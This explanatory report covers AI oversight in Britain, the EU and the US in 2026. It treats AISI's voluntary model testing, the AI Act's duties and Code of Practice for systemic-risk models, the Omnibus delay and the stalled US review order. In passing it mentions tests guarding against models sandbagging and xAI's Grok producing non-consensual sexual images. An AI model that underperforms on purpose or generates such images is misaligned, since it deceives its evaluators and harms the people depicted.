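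Britain did not send new models through a series of government bodies for approval, so Engadget was wrong that "multiple layers of oversight" confirm a model's safety before release. The word "layers" is still partly accurate. In 2024 AISI called its work a "supplementary layer of oversight", meaning a second check on top of the developers' own tests. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records Narayan's answer in the Commons on 20 May 2026, in which he named AISI, a growing industry of private firms that check AI products, and regulation at the point of use. Together, these could fairly be called a layered system for AI as a whole.

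The phrase "safety standards" is less accurate. AISI did not certify models as safe. In October 2024 it had only begun working to define thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that should lead to particular precautions, and to agree on those precautions with developers. It did not measure Mythos against any such threshold in its April 2026 evaluation. Tom's Hardware was closer when it wrote that AISI evaluated models against "safety benchmarks", if a benchmark means a set of tasks for measuring ability. Many readers will have taken it to mean a minimum that a model must reach, but Britain had not set one.

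### No AI bill in the King's Speech

Labour, Britain's governing party, had promised something stricter in its 2024 election manifesto: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, was more cautious and said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, quotes both promises and notes that the government had not yet introduced a bill.

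The government's next chance to announce an AI bill was the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, nine days after the Times's report about Washington. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), does not mention artificial intelligence. The accompanying notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills, three of them drafts, and none is an AI bill.

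The Regulating for Growth Bill is the one most easily mistaken for an AI bill. It would let ministers temporarily relax existing rules so that companies can try out new products under supervision, an arrangement officials call a sandbox. The notes on the bill mention AI among other technologies, and the change would make it easier to use AI in fields where current rules get in the way. But the bill would not require anyone to submit a frontier model for testing, and the notes describe no new powers for AISI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, also on the list, covers the security of essential services and their suppliers, which could be attacked by people using AI.

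While some officials in Washington were considering whether to make a review compulsory, the British government kept its own review voluntary. Oli Ritchie argued that summer that this no longer made sense, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He wrote that when Labour made its promise, the case for it rested largely on what future models might do, and that Mythos had since supplied the evidence. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

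### Was Britain best placed to oversee AI?

In a Bloomberg column of 7 May, *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, Parmy Olson (2026) argued that AI lacked government oversight and that Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it. She acknowledged that this might sound outrageous, given where the technology giants are based.

Several facts support the argument. AISI had more money than CAISI and several years of practice, and it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Security experts widely cited its results. CEPA made a fuller case later in the summer, pointing out that early political support and freedom to operate had helped AISI hire well, and that hiring from the leading laboratories had helped it win their trust. Britain was also on good terms with both Washington and Brussels, and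 belonged to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A government that does not want to rely on a company's own claims, or on secret American assessments, might well prefer a British assessment.

But AISI had no legal power to make companies submit their models for testing. It tested Mythos Preview because Anthropic, an American company, let it, and Anthropic could have refused or sent the model a month later. CEPA conceded that the institute could not impose decisions on companies or governments. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and is quoted in CEPA's article, doubted that any single outside tester could set standards for the world.

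Companies had reasons to cooperate. They received expert testing, some of it informed by secret knowledge about weapons that they could not get elsewhere, and a respected institute's approval could help their reputation. But a company will cooperate only as long as it thinks these benefits outweigh the delay and the risk of embarrassment. An institute may also hesitate to publish findings that a developer would hate, because it will want access to the next model. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring, because it said openly that it had found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested. However, most of its individual results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot really check whether it held back unwelcome findings.

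AISI could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but usually only after their release, when everyone else could download them too. In July, for example, it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. It had also found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI depended on American companies for early access to the strongest closed models, and indirectly on the American government, which asked developers in the autumn to let it test new models before Britain did.

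A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have given AISI leverage over any company that wanted British customers. It would have had much less effect on a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not intend to put on general sale anywhere.

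## What EU law required of the most capable models

By spring 2026 the EU had the kind of binding law that Britain had put off. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act had required companies offering general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them. Companies offering the most capable models also had to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. American developers had the same duties as European ones. If a model was already on the EU market when these rules took effect, the company had until August 2027 to comply.

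The Act applies to more than a general launch. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, a model reaches the EU market when a company supplies it there as part of its business, even free of charge. The guidelines' examples include online access and a copy on a customer's own computers, and none depends on the number of customers. A restricted launch such as Project Glasswing could therefore count if one of the partners used the model in the EU. A company's own use of a model can also count, for instance if a service it sells depends on it. But a model used only for research before any launch is outside these rules.

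### Which models carry systemic risk

The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent abilities or effects. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

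Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the Act also sets a threshold for training computation, which a company can work out in advance. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in Biden's order was ten times higher.

For large language models, the European Commission accepts a common approximation:

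C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of training operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens gives

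6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25.

This model is over the threshold by a fifth. With 8 trillion tokens the result would have been 9.6 × 10^24, just under it.

A company can also estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the training time. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations.

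The Commission allows an error of 30%, so the true figure for the 200-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to about 1.6 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The company must include later training and the computing it uses to produce private training data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. It can leave out the training of a larger model that it uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model trained this way may be more capable than expected from its total, and the Commission might then have to use its power to designate the model.

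The more common complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, in a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had still not committed to doing so in April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.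 The official text still used 10^25 at the end of July.

A company whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing risk, not as evidence that the model poses none.

### The duties in Articles 52, 53 and 55

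The first duty is to notify the European Commission of the model. The Commission's *Article 52* gives a company two weeks from when the model passes the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so notification can be due before training is complete. The notice must include the estimated number of operations and how the company calculated it. The Commission may therefore learn of a new frontier model months before anybody can use it, but at that stage it has only the estimate and the calculation behind it.

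The duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* apply to general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk. A company that provides such a model must keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model, and give them on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. It must also give other businesses enough information to build the model into their own products safely and legally. It needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Open-source developers do not have to prepare the technical documents for the AI Office or for other businesses unless their model carries systemic risk.

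For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four more duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

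These duties take up less than a page and do not specify how much risk is too much, how long testing should last or whether anyone outside the company has to take part. A company would look to the code of practice for answers.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

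The Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

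A signatory begins by writing a risk framework, which sets out how it will assess its models and respond to the risks it finds. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. AISI was studying much the same risks. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

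For each of the four dangers, the company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For instance, a company could define one tier as the ability to take over a small practice network like the one AISI used for Mythos Preview, and require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that reaches it. In its framework, the company must explain why a model that meets these conditions is acceptable, and predict when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

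The Code also requires a company to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or its safeguards may fail. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. In this respect the EU was stricter than Britain, which had set no minimum standard, although the company largely chooses where the EU's minimum lies.

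The testing rules require testers to try as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would, and to guard against sandbagging. Testers must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks and using most methods, compared with one to two weeks for the lightest level of testing that AISI was piloting in 2024.

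#### Outside evaluators

A signatory must also bring in external evaluators who are financially independent of it, outside its control and expert in the risk concerned. It has to give them enough access, time and information to do the job, and it may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, a protection AISI had been asking developers for. The conditions don't seem to rule out a foreign government body, so AISI could presumably be the external evaluator for a model on sale in the EU.

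One of two exceptions is that the company doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception should rarely help a model that is clearly more capable than everything before it. Its weakness is that the earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code existed, and so may never have had an outside evaluation.

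The company can also skip external evaluation if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more in practice, because the European Commission accepted in 2025 that the field of external evaluation was still developing and planned to take this into account in enforcement.

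#### Reports and deadlines

The company puts its findings into a model report for the AI Office. It has to explain how it developed the model, why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment and how it decided to release the model. The report contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It also has to outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

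The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If CAISI had tested an American developer's model in a classified setting, the developer might therefore have to withhold those results from EU regulators.

| Deadline | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission (a legal duty for non-signatories too) |
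| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Approve the risk framework, then send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment |
| By the time of release | Give the AI Office the model report |
| At least every six months after that | Update the report if the model is among the company's most capable, with some exceptions |

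The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim version without delay, with its reasons for accepting the risk. Even a report sent on time can arrive on the day of release, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Millions of people may therefore already be using the model when the AI Office reads the report.

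The rules on updates deal better with new versions of a model, such as the one that soon made AISI's first results for Mythos Preview out of date. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the company's case for accepting the risk, it must reassess the model and update the report before it offers the new version. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

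Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A signatory normally has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns of the model's involvement, which may be some time after the event.

The Code also asks companies to protect their models from theft, at least by insiders and by criminal or other non-state groups. It describes a non-state group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company must also protect against any other attackers it expects. It can drop these precautions once it has published the model's weights.

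### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the most relevant to who tests frontier models. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

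Meta refused to sign the Code, and no Chinese developer has signed it. These companies must still comply with the Act if they put a model on the EU market. But without the Code, there is no agreed answer to basic questions such as whether they need an outside evaluator, so the Commission has to judge each company's own way of complying.

The European Commission (2025) promised companies that signed the Code that it would focus enforcement on whether they followed it, which is more predictable than arguing over the text of Article 55 alone. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large and mainly American technology companies, complained that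 the Code was disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

### A developer judging its own model

In Britain, government staff tested frontier models themselves, but only when the developer agreed. The AI Act requires developers to test these models and report to the regulator. Developers do the testing themselves, with outside evaluators if they follow the Code. The Act does not require officials to test a model or approve it before release.

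Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to AISI for safety testing even though AISI had no legal power over the company. It did not give the model to the AI Office, which had legal authority. However, the AI Office has a right to documents about how a company trained its model, and AISI apparently did not get such documents for the top models.

The main weakness of the EU's approach is that developers largely judge their own models. The company writes the framework, sets the tiers, picks the outside evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has an obvious reason to judge its own model leniently if a rival is about to release a better one. To limit this, the Code requires larger companies to put risk monitoring under a senior manager who isn't also responsible for research or products, though that manager still works for the company.

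These duties are legally binding, whereas a developer that ignored AISI's advice broke no law. The duties also create written records. A signatory must keep its main documents for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can ask for more samples from any relevant test. If a company had hidden a bad result or applied its own criteria too loosely, officials could later compare what it did with what it wrote. The AI Office had been discussing companies' risk assessments with them since 2025, and from August 2026 it could also demand access to models and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026).

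This is a fair answer on deterrence, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to test honestly, even if the inspection comes a year later. It is a weaker answer to the danger that worried governments in April 2026, because a model like Mythos Preview could do serious damage within days of a mistaken release. If the company has published the weights, no regulator can recall every copy.

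Enforcement also depends on having enough people who can read a model report critically. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They cited AISI as an example to follow because it paid technical staff unusually well for a government body, hired them quickly and sent recruiters to California. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the safety team had 38 people a year later. That was well under half the size of AISI's technical staff. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office, but these still needed approval in the EU's 2027 budget.

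## 7 May 2026: the EU delays part of its AI Act

In spring 2026, EU negotiators were trying to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying on 2 August. They were not arguing about the Act's duties on frontier developers. They reached a deal on 7 May, three days after The New York Times's report about Washington, and commentators soon compared the two events.

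### Why the Commission proposed a delay

Companies were still waiting for technical standards that would explain how to comply with the high-risk rules. Andreas Splittgerber, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* that "the legislative text is very broad and defines the outcomes." The authorities also presume that a company following an official EU standard complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, each company has to work out its own method and hope that the regulator accepts it.

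The recitals (the statement of reasons) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that the AI Omnibus eventually became, attribute the delay to two problems. The standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up both the national authorities that would supervise the rules and the arrangements for checking certain systems before they go on sale.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 19 November 2025, was meant to deal with this, but it also had an economic purpose. Foo Yun Chee of Reuters described it as part of a drive to simplify digital rules after businesses complained that red tape was holding them back against American and Asian rivals. Trump had also threatened more tariffs if the EU kept fining or restricting American technology companies, according to AIhub, although his complaint was mainly about the Digital Services Act,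 a separate law on online platforms.

Critics thought that lobbyists had written the package. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cited an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures don't show whether the meetings changed the package. Some delay would have been hard to avoid even without lobbying, because the standards were missing. Lobbying probably mattered more in the dispute over which products the Act should cover, which nearly caused the package to fail.

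### The failed talks of 28 April

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement. Both accepted the same new dates for the high-risk rules, which is why Conventus Law found the later breakdown striking.

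They disagreed about AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and industrial machines. The AI Act sorts those laws into two lists. If a product's law is on the first list, the manufacturer must follow both that law and the Act's high-risk rules. If it is on the second, the high-risk rules don't apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the product law later. Parliament wanted to move laws from the first list to the second.

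German industry was eager for this. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Siemens said the reform had to end "double regulation", and that the trade association Digital Europe put the unnecessary costs at up to €31 billion. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, promised at the Hanover industrial fair on 19 April to push for exempting industrial AI, where possible, from a "regulatory straightjacket", Reuters reported.

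The other side feared that the EU would end up with a dozen versions of its AI rules, some weaker than the original. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". According to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the work on the standards, worried that changing the structure of the high-risk rules would undermine several years of his committee's work. An exemption might therefore have further delayed the standards, whose lateness was the main reason for postponing the rules.

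Four days after Merz's speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. The talks that began on 28 April broke down after 12 hours, at about two in the morning. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, blamed a "German EPP coup together with the far right". The EPP is the centre-right group that includes Merz's party. Arba Kokalari, an EPP member from Sweden and one of the two lead negotiators, said it was up to the Council to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

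Everyone in the failed talks wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, but the original date stood until a new law replaced it. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) pointed out that a deal, a vote in Parliament, the Council's approval and official publication all had to happen before August. Otherwise, companies that had counted on the extension would have to comply with rules that many of them had not prepared for.

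### The deal and the new dates

Negotiators tried again and reached agreement early on 7 May, after nine hours. Merz had meanwhile lobbied personally and won the support of France and Italy, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), a post in the small newsletter AI Central. He got much less than he wanted. Machinery moved to the second list, but medical devices, toys and lifts stayed on the first.

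Machinery will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must write matching ones into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products still on the first list, the Commission can waive particular requirements of the AI Act where the product's own law gives at least as much protection. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reported that the Greens and their allies said they had prevented German industry from getting further exemptions.

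The main dates changed as follows.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas ("stand-alone" systems) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems launched before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
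| Marking of AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, got another 16 months, and systems in products got a year.

The marking rule requires companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Here the negotiators were stricter than the Commission, which had wanted to give older systems until 2 February 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. (A statement by the Council described the final grace period as three months, but from 2 August to 2 December is four.)

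#### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Parliament and the Council added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly agreed. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

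A company may not offer a system designed to make such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The second ban matters more for a chatbot like Grok, which is not sold as a "nudifier" app. People who use an AI system to make the material also break the law, even if the system itself is lawful.

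#### Adoption

National ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March. The Council adopted it on 29 June. According to the law firm Garrigues, the text was published "at the very last minute", on 24 July. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

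### Systems that may never have to comply

The delay weakens the law for some systems, although The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that EU officials insisted it was "about timing, not watering down the law". The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before their start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so postponing that date by 16 months extended the exemption to every system launched in that time.

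Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of hiring software. If a company launches such a system before 2 December 2027 and doesn't substantially change it, the system may stay outside the Act indefinitely. The EU's amending law clarifies that the exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a company that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

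Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, feared that this would encourage companies to launch their riskiest systems early. The practical effect depends on how regulators interpret a "significant change". Vendors update most software constantly, so a strict regulator could bring many older systems under the rules fairly soon, while a lenient one could leave them out for years.

### What did not move

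The AI Omnibus postponed nothing for providers of frontier models. It changes the start dates in Article 113 of the AI Act for prohibited practices and high-risk systems, but leaves point (b) unchanged, under which the duties for general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was still due to start on 2 August 2026.

The package made one change to the rules for general-purpose models, removing the Commission's option to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. This had little practical effect because companies could still rely on a code that the Commission had assessed as adequate.

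Supervision of the biggest AI companies became tighter in one respect. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now oversees the system as well as the model, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. It now also oversees AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. When investigating these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order the company to give it access, and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. Without the change, national authorities would have had to do more of this work, and many of them did not yet exist.

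National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the package for a broad pause on AI regulation. The mistake would be understandable, because Kokalari had told Parliament, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara, who negotiated the package with her, told Parliament that it preserved the Act's architecture.

### How commentators compared Brussels and Washington

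*The Regulators Close — In Opposite Directions*, a post that week on a small blog called Libertaria, summed up the contrast between the US and the EU: "One deregulates. One regulates." Virgil, the pseudonymous blogger who wrote it, thought large companies would gain in both places because they could afford to deal with complicated rules in Europe and already had testing agreements in America.

Jordamøn, another pseudonymous author, came to a more careful conclusion a week later, writing that the US had "moved toward mandatory evaluation of frontier AI models", while the EU had delayed deadlines but kept its system for scrutinising the most powerful models. In Jordamøn's view, the two governments started from opposite positions and converged on the same priority.

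Craig McDonogh, a consultant who advises marketing executives, wrote only about Washington in Ethicore's *The Administration That Killed AI Safety Reviews* on 4 May, before the EU deal. He argued that the White House was returning to the kind of requirement it had recently criticised. In March it had called state AI laws "onerous", and now it was considering assessments before release, which some of those laws and the EU's AI Act also require. Biden's order had not set up a government review, so McDonogh exaggerated the return, as Platformer did. He also wrote that the administration had disbanded CAISI, which was in fact about to announce three new agreements. But he noticed that the review under discussion would not block a release, and concluded that the government mainly wanted to know what was coming.

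These three writers were commenting on other people's reporting, and what they wrote is not good evidence of what either government had decided. Larger outlets mostly covered the EU deal by itself, as a European retreat. The Register called it a "notable rollback", and Politico called it the first significant one for the EU's digital rules, according to The Week. Foo reported that critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech, but added that people still considered the rules the strictest in the world.

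Specialists were less impressed by the size of the change. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, spoke of "minor steps" in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The law firm Linklaters said negotiators had watered down the Commission's simplifications, which it had already found modest. The deal disappointed businesses that had hoped for a much lighter law.

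### Were they really moving in opposite directions?

The contrast depends on comparing different things, because the EU delayed rules on certain uses of AI while the White House was considering a review of frontier models. In the week of 7 May, the EU kept its binding duties for companies that make frontier models, whereas the United States had voluntary agreements and an unpublished idea. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that Europe did not need a new law to respond to Claude Mythos Preview, because the Act's provisions on systemic risk already applied to developers outside the EU.

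The Trump administration also wanted to loosen rules on uses of AI, and pushed harder for this than the EU did. The US had no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules, but many states had passed their own AI laws. A December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the order led several states, including Colorado, to repeal or narrow their laws.

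Jordamøn's comparison was right about Europe, but its account of the United States was already out of date on 14 May. The claim about mandatory evaluation relied heavily on Kevin Hassett's analogy with drug approval, which the White House had already backed away from, and the review that Trump set up in June was voluntary. Virgil's description of a federal agency deciding which models companies may release was wrong even at the time, because CAISI's agreements didn't give it that power.

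Hassett's version would have made the US rule for releasing frontier models stricter than the EU's, although the United States otherwise regulates AI more lightly. A US licensing system would have required official approval before every release, while in the EU a company judges its own model and reports to the AI Office.

The timing was also largely a coincidence. Parliament and the Council had both accepted the new high-risk dates by 26 March, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington, until 7 April, so the delay can't have been a reaction to the model or to Washington's response. The negotiators met again in early May because their first attempt had failed and the August deadline was close.

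A later argument for convergence contains a similar mistake in the other direction, comparing an American proposal for frontier models with the EU's rules for high-risk systems. In July, the GW Regulatory Studies Center found a draft bill in Congress, which would require independent audits of frontier developers, more demanding than the AI Act because EU manufacturers can often certify their own products. The bill's closest EU equivalent is the set of duties for models with systemic risk, under which signatories of the Code of Practice normally have to bring in outside evaluators.

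### The change of political mood

The remaining contrast is a change in what politicians on each side wanted to be seen doing, and in Washington that change was sudden. As late as February, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* (2026) described both governments as loosening their control over AI. Three months later, the White House was considering a review of new models. Virgil quoted Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, calling this "a 180" for an administration that had opposed any regulation. The administration retreated from Hassett's remark, but it did not go back to treating new models as solely the companies' business.

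Europe had been growing warier of regulation for much longer. In November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to help businesses compete. By spring 2026, Germany's chancellor was calling the Act a straitjacket, and the heads of companies including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral AI were warning that overregulation might put Europe out of the AI race. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a similar shift, from pride in being the world's leading AI regulator to worry about falling behind the United States and China. The worry was mostly that ordinary businesses had to comply with too many rules, and the same politicians still banned sexual deepfakes and kept the deadline for frontier models.

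Both governments continued to overstate their differences. At a G20 meeting in September, American officials still urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach, although their own government was by then reviewing some frontier models before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that she didn't see the difference as "so like black and white". She said American safeguards often came through court cases and state laws, but the concerns behind them were very similar.

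## May to August 2026: the US review becomes voluntary and unpublished

On 6 May Kevin Hassett compared the review of AI models to drug approval, but by 8 May officials were working on a draft order that required no approval. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyberattacks. But on 19 May ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on an order that would let intelligence agencies and others examine advanced models before release. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, described the scheme as voluntary and reported that Trump might sign as soon as 21 May.

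### Was there a compulsory draft?

Reports disagreed about whether companies would have a choice. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, which relied on other outlets' accounts of a leaked draft, warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over new models three months before launch. Gizmodo then obtained the text, which Politico had apparently published first. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days, and one clause said the scheme could not be read as a basis for compulsory licensing.

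The review was therefore voluntary in the draft that Trump was about to sign. The evidence for a compulsory version comes from two weeks earlier, when Politico reported plans for a "vetting regime" and Hassett made his remark. Both probably reflected a real proposal, but no text of it is known, and on 8 May Bloomberg was already describing a draft that did not make review compulsory. Most likely, some officials spent a few days pushing for a compulsory review but failed to get it.

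### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telephoned the president that morning without telling the officials who had prepared the order. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead, CyberScoop reported.

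Trump's supporters disagreed about this. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted him to sign the order.

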